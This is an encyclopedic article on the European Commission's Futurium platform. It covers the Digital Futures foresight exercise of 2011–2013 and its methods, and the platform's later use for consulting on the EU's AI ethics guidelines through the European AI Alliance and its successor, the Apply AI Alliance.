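# Futurium, the European Commission's online platform for foresight and consultation

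## What Futurium is and how it came about

Futurium is a website on which the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, invites people to discuss EU policy. The Commission owns the site, and DG CONNECT, its directorate-general (department) for communications networks, content and technology, runs it. Futurium matters to AI policy mainly because since 2018 it has hosted the European AI Alliance, an open forum through which the Commission's expert group took comments on its draft ethics guidelines for AI. DG CONNECT originally built the site for Digital Futures, a foresight project of 2011 to 2013 in which members of the public described life in 2050.

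### Foresight

Foresight is the structured exploration of several possible futures to inform decisions, whereas forecasters try to predict which outcome will occur. Robert Madelin, the department's director-general, told the first Digital Futures workshop that the project did not want a "predict and control" approach because uncertainty could arise at many points before 2050 (European Commission, *First Core Foresight Workshop*, 2012).

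Foresight can work in two directions. Exploratory foresight starts from trends visible today and follows them forward. For example, if people keep living longer, what happens to pensions and the length of careers? Normative foresight starts from a future that somebody wants, such as a world without unemployment, and works back to the steps that would lead there, a technique called backcasting. An exploratory scenario has to be plausible to be any good, but a normative vision can be improbable and still useful because it records what people hope for. At the workshop, participants rated new models of democracy as desirable and high in impact but not very likely, while they thought invisible technology was likely but hardly wanted it.

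Digital Futures was mostly normative. The European Commission's *A Journey into 2050 Visions and Policy Challenges*, the project's final report, gives two reasons. First, the team wanted contributions from anyone, and it is easier to ask a stranger to describe a future than to ask for a trend analysis built on numerical models. Second, the target year was distant. The team considered 2030 and 2050 and chose 2050, partly because other Commission exercises already looked 10 to 20 years ahead and partly to free participants from the influence of current trends. They added some exploratory work, projecting current trends forward, because research in information technology runs over decades.

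The officials acknowledged that the choice had drawbacks. Most of what they collected expressed aspirations and gave little evidence about what was likely to happen. They also expected policymakers with urgent problems to be skeptical of thinking that far ahead.

### Where the project came from

The European Commission credits Madelin, who sponsored Digital Futures, with the initial idea of using advanced technology to try out "future-proof" ways of making policy. A small group of officials with different backgrounds got permission to experiment, on the understanding that even a failure would produce lessons worth sharing.

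Franco Accordino headed the task force. The department, then still called DG INFSO (Information Society and Media), had already run an exercise on "digital science", and Accordino had been presenting the ideas from that exercise as assistant to one of the directors. In *Digital Science and its impact on Scientific Societies*, his slides for a computer science meeting in Prague, Accordino (2010) sketched a vision for 2030 in which science would become "participative" and would happen "in silico" (through computer models and simulations). One open question in the slides was how to improve the links between science and policy.

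Accordino's announcement of Futurium, which survives as a reprint in the P2P Foundation's *Franco Accordino on Policy Making 3.0 in the EU Futurium*, uses both ideas again, this time for policy. Members would contribute their hopes for the future, and the platform would set these beside evidence from data and numerical models. Accordino called this scheme Policy Making 3.0.

The project was partly a response to the complaint that policymakers did not look far enough ahead. Neelie Kroes, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, wrote in the foreword to the final report that their expectations were "short term and linear" and merely extended what was already happening. The aim stated in the invitation to the first workshop, the European Commission's *Digital Futures Workshop* (2012), was to make policymaking "more proactive, agile and anticipatory". At the workshop, Accordino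 pointed out that the EU had targets for 2020, such as a 20% cut in its carbon footprint, and asked what targets it wanted after that. The department also wanted ideas ready for the new European Parliament and Commission that would take office in 2014.

The other complaint was that foresight was closed to citizens. In most Commission projects, experts and officials supplied the material, and the public at best answered a survey about the finished report. Kroes insisted that Futurium should not be "just another report by experts from Brussels". Officials linked this to rising euroscepticism and falling confidence in politics, and hoped that policies people had helped write would have more legitimacy.

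Facebook and Twitter already existed, so neither complaint obviously required a new website. Accordino argued for one because social networks had too little structure and official surveys had too much. Anyone can speak on a social network, but members post whatever they like in whatever form, so officials can't easily extract evidence from their posts. Official surveys are highly structured, but their length puts people off. Futurium was an attempt at something in between, an informal site that sorted each contribution into a fixed type.

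In its early months the project was less open than intended. Department staff proposed whom to invite to the first workshop, and only about a fifth of the 60 participants were women. Later in-person events were also largely by invitation, so any openness the project achieved depended heavily on the website.

### From spring 2011 to December 2013

Published start dates for Digital Futures range from spring to autumn 2011, while Kroes's foreword gives autumn 2012. The dates are compatible because they refer to different events. According to the European Commission, the project began in spring 2011 and had a kick-off meeting in Brussels that September, which is presumably the launch that the final report dates to autumn 2011. Kroes was dating the "Futurium foresight exercise", the online part. In April 2012 the Commission had only a basic web page and was still promising to launch an "online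 participatory lab" soon. A Commission announcement from autumn 2013, republished in EU Reporter's *What future do you want?*, describes the visions on Futurium as the result of "the past year". Autumn 2012 is thus a reasonable date for the start of the public campaign.

The first full workshop took place on 29 and 30 March 2012. The organisers then planned an online event in May, a workshop on policy options in July, a first draft of the visions by the end of October and a closing conference in Brussels in October 2013. They treated such plans as provisional, and most of the later changes came about because nobody could predict when people would write online, or how much.

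The work intensified in 2013. A series of webinars began in March, with speakers on subjects from parenting to open science, and in April the team started to condense the public's entries. In June, contractors under the Joint Institute for Innovation Policy (JIIP) began a six-month assignment to stock the site's library of evidence. DG CONNECT presented the eleven resulting themes in Vilnius in early November and kept a public vote on them open until the end of the month. The task force ended in December 2013, which is usually given as the project's end date, but staff kept condensing and interpreting the material until spring 2014.

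### From foresight tool to general platform

The website outlived the project, helped by the team's solution to an earlier problem. A foresight exercise moves in stages, and contributors must stop editing the entries before anyone can hold a meaningful vote on them, but people on a social site keep editing. The team therefore separated the site from the exercise. Futurium would stay open indefinitely, and analysts could apply foresight methods to its contents whenever they wished. The site was then no longer tied to foresight, and the Commission adopted it as a general tool for its departments. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, also adopted it.

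Rose and colleagues interviewed one of Futurium's developers for a study of the EU's digital tools for participation. The developer said the new platforms used "a much simpler engagement model" than the structured approach of Digital Futures. The site no longer had tools for drawing knowledge out of social networks and fetching real-world data, which the Commission instead offered to its departments in a text-analysis program called Doris. The developer estimated that Futurium implemented about 40% of Policy Making 3.0 and thought the original idea might have been too ambitious. Combining crowd opinions with evidence from big data would need long-term investment beyond Futurium's scope.

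Each Commission team got its own space on Futurium, with its own topic, landing page and choice of tools. Rose and colleagues counted 15 of these "engagement activities" on 12 November 2018. In one, people contributed to the Urban Agenda, an EU programme for cities, and in another they voted for the winner of an innovation prize. More than 6,000 people had registered by then. Users also had some say in the redesign. At three public workshops in 2015 and 2016, participants asked for better-structured discussions, more feedback and an overview of what had happened to each proposal, and DG CONNECT changed parts of the design in response.

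DG CONNECT's own staff built the first version of Futurium cheaply from open-source components. It runs on Drupal, a widely used open-source system for managing websites, and any public administration in Europe may download the tool for free from Joinup, an EU repository of reusable software. The developer put the initial cost at around 100,000 euros, but that sum leaves out maintenance, hosting and curation. Curation was a large part of Digital Futures. Staff and contractors expanded 87 of the public's entries from about 100 pages of text to more than 500, so the whole exercise must have cost considerably more. Madelin called the approach a "good value investment" in the autumn 2013 announcement, but gave no figures that would let a reader check the claim.

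### Futurium today

DG CONNECT publishes a few statistics about the site. The newest, for July 2026, are on the European Commission's *About* page. The table compares them with figures from a September 2025 version of the page and with earlier counts.

| | Digital Futures | November 2018 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | over 1,800 | over 6,000 | almost 28,000 | almost 30,000 |
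| Groups | a single project | 15 activities | 100 communities, 72 subgroups | 97 communities, 70 subgroups |
| Visitors per month | no figure | no figure | 16,000 | 160,000 |

The visitor figures in the last row look wrong. They differ by exactly one zero, and a tenfold rise would be very odd when membership rose by about 7% in those ten months and the number of groups fell slightly. One of the figures is probably a typing error, though the Commission has not said which.

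Membership is a firmer number, but it measures accounts rather than activity, so it includes people who signed up and never wrote anything. Such accounts should not last indefinitely, because the European Commission's *Privacy Statement* says that the Commission deletes a member's data five years after their last interaction with the platform, unless the member asks to stay.

### Who can read, join and post

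Anyone can read the public groups without an account, but commenting, posting or "liking" something requires registration through EU Login, the Commission's common sign-in system. Members need not be EU citizens, according to the European Commission's *FAQ*. When spam is heavy, staff check new registrations by hand, which can take up to 72 hours. The menus are available in all the EU's official languages, and members can have individual posts translated on request, but search covers only English content.

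According to the European Commission's *Joining a Group* guide, any member can join a public group at once, but managers must approve each request to join a private one. Some private groups are unlisted and can be joined only by invitation. One private group is the "Stakeholders' Catalogue" for the AI forum, now renamed the Apply AI Alliance. On Futurium's home page, the Commission describes the catalogue as its "phonebook" of people who want to attend official events and shape AI policy.

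Any visitor can see the name of someone who posts in an open group, as well as their organisation and department if they gave these to EU Login. The European Commission's *Use Policy* permits criticism of policies but forbids personal attacks, misinformation and party campaign material that moderators have not approved. Moderators may remove a post without notice and can suspend or ban repeat offenders.

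Members cannot open a group themselves. A Commission unit or another official Commission body has to endorse the request, and the group's managers must take a training course before it goes live, a process of about two weeks. Each group has up to three managers, some of whom may come from outside the Commission. Visitors are asked on the home page whether they "need an online community with a European agenda", but a citizen with a new subject must first find an official willing to adopt it. The public can say a good deal on the present platform, but only on subjects that the Commission has decided to open. On Digital Futures, anyone could write an entry on a future of their own choosing or host a conversation about it.

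## How the foresight exercise turned public contributions into themes

The Digital Futures project handled the public's contributions in two stages. People first wrote and rated entries on Futurium. Staff and contractors then selected, rewrote and grouped the entries, a stage the project called sense-making. *Digital Futures*, the European Commission's final report, describes the writing stage as "bottom-up" and sense-making as "top-down".

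### Policy Making 3.0 in theory and in use

Policy Making 3.0, the model behind the site, uses the metaphor of a collective brain, with scientific evidence as the "left hemisphere" and people's hopes as the "right hemisphere". Officials thought that opinions, lobbying and ideology often prevail over evidence in ordinary policymaking. Collecting hopes and evidence separately would in principle let policymakers tell them apart.

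The model had three layers:

1. **Futures.** Members described either a vision (a snapshot of the world at some later date) or a long-lasting trend. They could also link futures, for example by asking what would have to happen before "a world without unemployment".
2. **Policy ideas.** Members proposed specific, measurable actions that would help bring a future about, and examined their strengths and weaknesses.
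3. **Simulated actors.** In large online role-playing games, players would take the part of the Commission, a national government or an affected group and react to a proposed policy. Officials could then revise the policy before trying it on anyone real.

Digital Futures fully used only the first layer. The team left out the games to keep things simple. Anyone could post policy ideas, but the team did not take them into account "in order not to interfere with ongoing policies". The developer whom Rose and colleagues interviewed gave a similar reason, saying that DG CONNECT wanted to stay independent and not anticipate the incoming Commission's plans.

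That is a respectable reason for civil servants to hold back, but it fits badly with what the project told people when inviting them to contribute. In the announcement that the P2P Foundation reprinted, Accordino presented Futurium as a place to "co-create ideas for future European policies". The developer also recalled telling participants that the team would summarise their policy ideas along with their visions and pass both on. The project also planned to have foresight experts generate policy options in workshops during the last part of sense-making.

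The team also scaled back the evidence half of the model. The designers had assumed that evidence would come from continuous observation of the real world, but the team settled for a library of references. Doris, a text-analysis program that the Commission later offered separately, groups responses and clusters frequently used words, and it can help with text in several languages. It helps officials sort what people have written but doesn't check it against data about the world. The developer estimated that the later platform, Futurium, implemented about 40% of the model. Digital Futures had one working layer out of three and a simplified library, which suggests a similar share.

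### What the votes could measure

Members could vote on how desirable and how likely each future was. Officials called the desirability vote a gut reaction and the likelihood vote the rational view. For policy ideas, the final report lists votes on impact and support, but the announcement in EU Reporter lists impact and plausibility. This difference hardly mattered because the team set the policy ideas aside.

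Asking two questions made sense because people often want things they do not expect. At the project's first full workshop, participants listed the five or six most likely developments and the most desirable ones. The two lists in the European Commission's *First Core Foresight Workshop* (2012) have no items in common. Inequality was on the likely list, and the desirable list included empathy and "Work will not change".

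An average can still hide a lot. In this invented example, ten people rate the likelihood of two futures from 0 to 100.

| Invented future | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Most Europeans work a four-day week | all ten voters give 50 | 50 |
| Robots do all farm work | five voters give 95, five give 5 | 50 |

Everyone is unsure about the four-day week. Everyone is confident about farm robots, but they split into two opposing camps, so half of them are badly wrong. The average doesn't show this difference, but the standard deviation does, at 0 for the four-day week and 45 for the robots. A policymaker would want to find out who is in each camp, because the five optimists might be agricultural engineers or might only have been influenced by the same film.

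The likelihood vote had another weakness that better arithmetic cannot fix. The project asked members how probable a future was "irrespective of the timeframe", so nobody could ever mark an estimate wrong. A four-day week that has not arrived by the end of 2030, for example, might still arrive in 2060. If a member instead gave a 30% chance that most Europeans will work a four-day week by the end of 2030, anyone could check the forecast in January 2031. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster would score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the four-day week had arrived and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it had not, and lower is better. Over many forecasts, the scores show whose estimates deserve more weight.

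This is tolerable for normative foresight, since an improbable vision can still be useful, but nobody could show that the "rational" votes were any good.

The established method closest to Futurium's is probably real-time Delphi. In an ordinary Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers in between. EUMEPLAT (2023), a European research project on media, traces Delphi to the RAND Corporation in the early 1960s and describes it as a "controlled debate". Real-time Delphi has no rounds. Participants see the running results online and can change their answers at any time. Futurium was looser than this, because members could rewrite an entry after others had voted on it.

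Delphi organisers also tend to publish their numerical results. The Millennium Project, an international foresight network, lists two average scores for each proposal in one of its exercises, such as 6.72 and 5.62 for international AI standards with a system to enforce them. The Futurium final report has no such list. The *final draft of strategic approach for Horizon 2020*, a planning paper for the EU's 2014–2020 research programme, describes more than 100 futures on the site as "rated for desirability", so votes did exist. If the vote totals survive, they are probably in the archived copy of the site.

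### Who took part

The European Commission's participation figures don't quite agree. According to the summary of the final report, more than 3,500 people took part in over 100 events, including more than 30 webinars. According to its last pages, 3,500 people "co-created" the content of Futurium. Elsewhere, the report credits the futures to only "hundreds" of people. Hundreds is more believable, as the site held just over 200 futures and people who attended a webinar did not necessarily write a future.

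Membership was over 1,800 according to the final report and over 2,000 according to Rose and colleagues, who may have used a later count. The final report's summary gives the number of expert interviews as 35, but its chapter on activities gives 60 (20 videos, 30 podcasts and 10 texts). The summary may be out of date.

The figures also don't show how many people voted or whether they resembled the population of Europe. The developer was pleased with the mix and said the project had reached students, teachers and people who had never heard of DG CONNECT. Rose and colleagues inferred from the final report that participants were mostly scientists, innovators, students and policymakers. Both descriptions could be true, but neither suggests that the participants were a cross-section of the public.

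The library of evidence held more than 1,800 entries, and the contractors' annotation project supplied 986 of them. JIIP, which led the project, describes one of its tasks as adding references to existing futures "in order to substantiate their evidence base". The researchers thus started from a claim and looked for sources to support it, and JIIP does not list looking for contradictory sources among its tasks. In Policy Making 3.0, evidence was supposed to be a separate input that could show people's hopes to be unrealistic, but in practice much of it was added to support them.

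### From 200 entries to 87

The team began sense-making by checking what people had and had not written about. They sorted the entries under six headings (science and technology, economy, society, personal life, governance, and environment) and drew a radar diagram for each, a circular chart divided into wedges for topics such as taxation or jobs. The centre represents the present, and each ring outwards is about 15 years later, up to 2050. Each entry was plotted by topic and period, so an empty area marked a subject or period that nobody had covered.

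The entries covered all the periods about equally, which surprised the researchers. They had expected most entries to be about the near term, because that is what people new to foresight usually think about. Coverage of topics was much less even. People had written a lot about ageing but little about other changes in the population. There was hardly anything on new materials, taxation or leisure and nothing on the shadow economy, and the team judged that the whole environment heading had too few entries.

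The team treated these gaps as defects to repair, not as a possible finding about what participants cared about. It added missing topics from the priorities of Horizon 2020, then chose 87 entries for further work according to their relevance to that programme. The EU institutions had set those priorities outside Futurium, so an entry on another subject had little chance of going further, however many people liked it. The final report does not mention desirability or likelihood votes as a reason for choosing any of the 87.

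Most of the chosen entries were one paragraph long. Editors expanded each to two to five pages and increased its citations from one or two to 7 to 15. They also gave each entry a time horizon, linked it to related futures and wrote questions to prompt discussion. They merged "challenges" and "opportunities" into a single list of questions, partly because the same development is often both. The text grew from about 100 pages to more than 500, so the editors supplied at least four-fifths of it, even if they kept every original sentence.

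### The eleven themes and the missing results

The team then merged the futures into eleven themes. It put five under "People", with the slogan "The singularity is approaching!", and six under "Systems", with the slogan "The matrix is no longer fiction!"

| Theme | What it describes |
|---|---|
| **People** | |
| A trans-humanistic era | Implants extend memory and other human abilities |
| Super-centenarian societies | Regrown organs and nano-robots lengthen healthy life |
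| Hyper-connected human | The internet joins the physical and virtual worlds |
| Cradle-to-grave, work and play | People change jobs all their lives, and permanent jobs disappear |
| Learning | Education is lifelong and tailored to each person |
| **Systems** | |
| New actors, new polarities | Online communities challenge elected representatives |
| Re-inventing media | Social media displace editorial media |
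| Art, sciences, humanities | Artists and scientists combine to tackle global problems |
| Cities, villages and communities | Megacities grow, and villages share their digital network |
| New economic models | Production becomes local, and people print many goods at home |
| Pursuing global peace | Rule by a few competes with shared leadership |

The team planned to rank the themes with a survey. Respondents would give each theme an impact and a probability from 0 to 100, and a date of 2015, 2020 or 2050. According to a European Commission memo (2013), Kroes opened the public vote on 5 November 2013. People voted on the themes' relevance and timing, and the Commission said the results would help it make better funding decisions. The timing question partly fixed the problem of undated likelihood votes, though the start of a trans-humanistic era is hard to date.

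The final report's table for the survey has eleven rows but no numbers, even though the vote closed at the end of November 2013 and Andok (2022), in *Digital Futures and Social Sustainability*, dates the report to 2014. The Commission does not seem to have published the results elsewhere, so outsiders cannot tell how many people voted or which themes they preferred.

### One theme from entries to backcast

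To backcast a theme, the team arranged the futures behind it as stepping stones, according to when each would mature and how it connected to the others.

The diagram for "Cradle-to-grave, work and play" draws on entries such as "Future of Jobs and New Welfare Models", "Ubiquitous lifelong learning" and "Increasing intelligence of autonomous systems". The team used this material to write a one-page description of life in 20 to 30 years. In it, people change jobs as their needs and hopes change, robots do all manual work from agriculture to construction, and old jobs disappear faster than new ones appear.

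The team listed key issues, including the choice between a society in which a few people work hard while many are unemployed and one in which many people work less. It then applied Verge, a framework for asking how a change might affect the ways people define, relate, connect, create, consume and destroy things. Under "define", the analysts asked whether society would need a guaranteed basic income. Under "destroy", they expected "massive disruption particularly among the 99%".

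The backcast itself works backwards from the end state. Read forwards, it goes roughly like this:

- **Near term:** Job losses outpace job creation, remote working becomes normal and people retrain online.
- **Mid term:** Short contracts and job sharing become the norm. Colleagues meet almost entirely through virtual technology, and tension grows between people with and without work.
- **Long term:** AI does most routine administration, and robots do most manual labour in factories and on farms. Wealthy European countries pay all citizens a stipend that covers basic needs.

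Each step is plausible enough, but the order is inconsistent. In the mid term, tension grows despite a stipend that many nations have already introduced, yet the stipend appears only in the long term. An editor should have caught this, since a backcast is meant to put events in order.

The mood also shifts within a few pages. In the opening description, citizens "will do what they like, irrespective of their age", while in the Verge analysis both blue-collar and white-collar workers find "job availability gutted". The hopeful and gloomy passages may come from different people, but no sentence in the theme is attributed to a participant or an editor. The project counted this theme among its "positive possible futures", although the workshop participants had put "Work will not change" on their list of desirable developments. The workshop had only 60 invited participants, but there is no mention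 in the theme that anyone had hoped for the opposite.

### The project's lessons, and whose themes they were

The first lesson officials drew was "If you build it, they will come - maybe." They admitted that the original design did not suit all the foresight tasks. The developer told Rose and colleagues that going viral is very hard, "especially on policy topics and foresight".

Another lesson was that crowds are diverse but not always well informed. Thinking about the distant effects of advanced science takes knowledge that most people lack, and scientists may dismiss what the public writes. Many experts, however, knew the concepts of foresight no better than lay people did. The project itself used the word "vision" a little loosely, for any snapshot of the future, whereas researchers in the field usually keep it for a future that somebody prefers.

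In the summary of the final report, the European Commission presents Futurium as a way to streamline "otherwise expensive traditional foresight processes". In the conclusions, officials write that bringing crowdsourced material up to even a minimal technical standard takes "a considerable investment of time and resources". Both could be true if free contributions save more than the editing costs, but the report includes no budget to show whether they do.

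The editing was defensible, since a paragraph from a student is not enough to base research policy on, and somebody had to turn 200 scattered entries into something officials would read. Participants also had a real influence on the subject matter, because the editors built on entries that the public had started. But the published record does not show that public preferences decided which entries were kept or which themes came first. The themes are therefore better read as the work of officials and contractors who drew on the public's entries than as a measure of what Europeans wanted.

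The final report's conclusions also include "Three messages from futurizens" (members of Futurium). One message is that policymakers should put science and technology at the centre of future policies. The members may well have believed this, especially if many of them were scientists, but one would also expect a department that funds technology research to reach this conclusion. The report gives no count of entries or votes to show how many members agreed.

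## How Futurium was used to gather views on AI policy

In April 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy in which it promised ethical guidelines and a broad forum for discussing AI. In June it appointed a group of experts to write the guidelines and opened the forum on Futurium.

### The expert group and the European AI Alliance

The Commission chose the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) from nearly 500 applicants. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. The group had to write ethics guidelines for organisations that build or use AI, and recommendations to governments on policy and investment.

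The forum was called the European AI Alliance, and anyone could apply to join. Official descriptions differ on which body was supposed to guide the other. According to the European Commission's *The European AI Alliance*, the Commission created the Alliance "to steer the work of" the expert group. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group at DG CONNECT, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the expert group acted as the Alliance's steering group. Smuha's account fits what happened better, because the experts wrote and adopted the text, while Alliance members could comment on it but had no vote.

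*Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (Rugani, 2023) describes how people joined the Alliance. Applicants signed in with EU Login and filled in a form, which staff usually approved within a few hours. The form asked for their country and whether they were joining as individuals or for an organisation. They also had to choose which interest they represented from a list of twelve, including industry, academia, trade unions, NGOs and churches. The list had no option for ordinary citizens, so even people who represented nobody had to pick one of the twelve.

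Members could start discussions in a forum, share documents in an open library and describe their own methods in a section called "Trustworthy AI in practice". They could also write posts for the Alliance's blog, which its editors had to approve. An events section announced meetings, including the Alliance's own assemblies. The first assembly took place in Brussels on 26 June 2019, and more than 1,400 people watched the second online in October 2020.

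The Alliance had 2,656 members on 4 February 2019, and Smuha put the number at over 3,500 that summer. The Commission does not seem to have published a later count for the Alliance alone, only totals for all of Futurium.

### The consultation on the draft guidelines

The expert group published its draft on 18 December 2018, six months after its first meeting. Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy, urged people to join the Alliance and send feedback, in an announcement preserved in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Have your say*. Members and non-members could submit formal responses through a web form on Futurium, and members could also discuss the draft in the forum.

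The original deadline was 18 January 2019, which gave people 31 days, including Christmas and New Year. In *Stakeholder Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*, the European Commission told Alliance members that the deadline would move to 1 February after "a considerable number of requests". The extension gave people 45 days in total.

AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) included a list of "critical concerns", such as autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and identifying people without their consent. In a note above the list, the expert group said its members had not agreed on how far these uses of AI raised concerns, and asked respondents for their views. In a second note, it called the part on longer-term risks "highly controversial". That part covered AI systems that might become conscious, make their own moral judgements or repeatedly improve themselves without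 supervision.

The Commission received 506 contributions through the form. It published those whose senders had agreed, under their names or anonymously, but does not seem to have published a breakdown by type of respondent or by country. In a notice to members, it describes the respondents only as a "wide array". Researchers could produce a breakdown from the published responses, but it would not be simple to interpret, because some contributions were not independent of one another. CLAIRE, a network of European AI research laboratories, had nine experts on ethical, legal and social issues write an official response and also encouraged its wider community to comment, which led to "a large number of individual submissions".

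Several organisations published their comments on the draft guidelines. ETNO, which represents European telecoms operators, supported the draft but wanted the final text to agree fully with existing law and to match obligations to the level of risk. It also asked what organisations would commit to by formally endorsing the guidelines, an option the draft had promised. EPSU (2019), a federation of public service unions, stressed the need for a sound regulatory framework, which voluntary guidelines could not provide. In its *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research institute in Cambridge, suggested additional methods, including learning from the cybersecurity community.

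The most critical of these responses is the European Humanist Federation's *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*. The draft guidelines stated that AI's benefits outweigh its risks "on the whole", and the federation objected that the experts had given no convincing evidence for this. It also argued that informed consent was too weak a basis for trustworthy AI, since people routinely click "agree" without thinking. It wanted society to control AI continuously, through a European observatory where users could report incidents, much as happens in aviation and nuclear power.

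### From the draft to the final text

The expert group had little time to use the feedback. According to the timetable in Metzinger's slides, members were to discuss the main feedback on 14 February, 13 days after the consultation closed, and aim for consensus in principle on the first two of the three chapters at the same meeting. They were to deliver the finished guidelines to the Commission on 20 March, and the public version appeared on 8 April 2019.

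The structure survived, but the text changed in several places.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of "trustworthy AI" | Ethical purpose (which included obeying the law) and technical robustness | Lawful, ethical and robust |
| Principles | Do good, do no harm, autonomy, justice, explicability | Respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability |
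| Requirements | Ten | Seven, including societal and environmental well-being |
| Conflicts between principles | A short passage with "no set way" to resolve them | A section on trade-offs |
| Data protection | The group's own terms | Terms in line with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law |
| Longer-term risks | A section | A footnote |

("Explicability" means that people can find out how an AI system works and why it reached a decision.)

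The experts reduced the ten requirements to seven mostly by merging them. They combined eight of the old requirements into four pairs, such as robustness with safety and privacy with data governance. They kept accountability and transparency as they were and added societal and environmental well-being. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), this new requirement covers future generations and other living beings as well as the people who use a system.

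Together with the final text, the expert group published a summary of the main comments and its replies. Smuha links several changes directly to the consultation:

- **Trade-offs:** Respondents asked what to do when two principles conflict. The new section allows some balancing but treats certain rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, an organisation should not go ahead with the system in that form.
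- **Law and ethics:** Many respondents thought the draft confused legal duties with ethical ones, and some suspected an attempt to avoid regulation. A small "legal task force" went through the text, and "lawful" became a separate part of the definition.
- **Geographical scope:** The draft aimed at trustworthy AI "made in Europe". Respondents found this too narrow, because a system built elsewhere can also harm people in Europe.
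- **Structure:** Respondents wanted clearer links between the chapters and more attention to the context in which an organisation uses AI.

Rugani presents the other main changes as suggestions that the experts adopted, including the GDPR terms, the new requirement and the removal of "do good". The experts dropped "do good" because it could not be a moral imperative in every case, since a mathematician doing basic research, for instance, may have no particular benefit in mind. Improving well-being remained a goal of trustworthy AI but was no longer a principle.

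It is harder to say how much the public's comments caused these changes. Smuha names "do good" as one of the most disputed points within the expert group, so the group might have dropped it anyway. The draft already mentioned harm to the environment and animals under "do no harm", so the new requirement gave more weight to an existing idea. The experts also took comments from representatives of the member states, whom they met on 22 January. ETNO's request for consistency with existing law fits the final text well, but others had asked for much the same thing.

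The expert group asked the public about longer-term risks, and respondents disagreed as sharply as the experts did. The group argued about the question until the last hour of its last meeting. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the section on these risks stayed. In the resulting footnote, some members regard such risks as possible, while "many others consider this unrealistic".

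### Objections to the process

Some of the strongest criticism came from inside the expert group. Metzinger and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando were responsible for drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed several, including citizen scoring and research on autonomous weapons. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pressed for the term to be removed from the whole document, and it was. The public draft already used the milder heading "critical concerns", so the experts had apparently begun to soften the language before outsiders could comment.

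Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thought industry had too many seats. Including lobby associations, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, half the group, and only four experts in ethics. Pachl also said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, had played down the risks of AI and helped to remove the red lines. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

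Smuha replies that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could have written a dissenting opinion, and none did. But consensus makes it easier for a faction to block others' wording, which is roughly what Metzinger describes. Smuha argues more convincingly that the most heated disputes were not simply between industry and everyone else. Dignum and Floridi, who reportedly wanted the long-term risks left out, were both academics.

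Smuha coordinated the process, and Metzinger and Pachl had lost arguments in it, so none of them is a neutral source. Metzinger still considered the result much better than anything China or the United States had produced.

The other common complaint was about time, because the experts had nine months to finish the guidelines while also working on their second document. Smuha writes that the timetable drew heavy criticism, "not least from within" the group, and notes that another Commission expert group had the same nine months but only nine members. Smuha defends the pace, arguing that AI was developing quickly and that the guidelines were only a starting point. People outside the group got two more weeks to comment, and the experts got more time for the assessment list, which was one part of their work.

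### Testing the assessment list

The third chapter of the guidelines turned the seven requirements into questions for organisations to ask themselves. One is whether they have assessed which forms of attack their system could be vulnerable to. The experts had wanted to try the list on real cases before publishing it but could not do so in time, so they published it as a pilot version and persuaded the Commission to organise a test.

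The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and over 350 stakeholders took part. The Commission collected feedback in three ways:

1. Everyone who registered received an online survey.
2. Selected organisations from different sectors gave in-depth interviews.
3. Anyone could upload feedback and examples of good practice through the European AI Alliance.

Rugani gives the Alliance most of the credit for improving the list. This seems too generous, because the Alliance was only one of the three channels and the Commission has not said how much each contributed.

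In the first consultation, in January 2019, respondents judged a text without trying it out, and many of their disagreements were about values or the distant future. In the pilot, a company could try the questions on an actual product and report which ones it could not answer, which made the feedback easier to act on.

The expert group presented the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), on 17 July 2020. It is more detailed than the 2019 list, with extra guidance on complying with the law and dealing with specific risks. Organisations use it to assess themselves. It is available as a PDF and as an interactive web tool, which users could reach through the Alliance's pages on Futurium.

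### From the European AI Alliance to the Apply AI Alliance

After the expert group's mandate ended with ALTAI, the Alliance held further assemblies and served as one of the channels for comments on the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. The Commission also used the forum for narrower questions. In one post, it asked for feedback on a draft about European Digital Innovation Hubs, centres that help companies and public bodies adopt digital technology.

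On 8 October 2025 the Commission replaced the forum with the Apply AI Alliance as part of its Apply AI Strategy, which aims to get more European industries and public services to use AI. data.europa.eu's *The Apply AI Alliance* describes the new forum as a continuation of the old one with more attention to carrying out policy, particular sectors and real uses of AI. Old posts on Futurium now appear under the new name.

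The intended membership also seems to have shifted. The Commission had described the original Alliance as a dialogue with citizens, consumer organisations and trade unions, among others. *Commission launches the Apply AI Alliance to shape European AI policies* lists AI providers, industry leaders, academia and the public sector. Consumer groups and unions can still join, and the notice's topic tags include "human rights and democracy", but the Commission no longer names these groups among the main participants.

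The new Alliance has a more formal role than the old one. The Commission calls it a "governance system" and the main point of contact between policymakers and people who work on AI. Members can follow Commission news, share opinions and discuss their own sector. An AI Observatory supports these discussions and supplies analysis for policymakers. The European Humanist Federation proposed a similarly named observatory in 2019, but its purpose was to let the public control AI.

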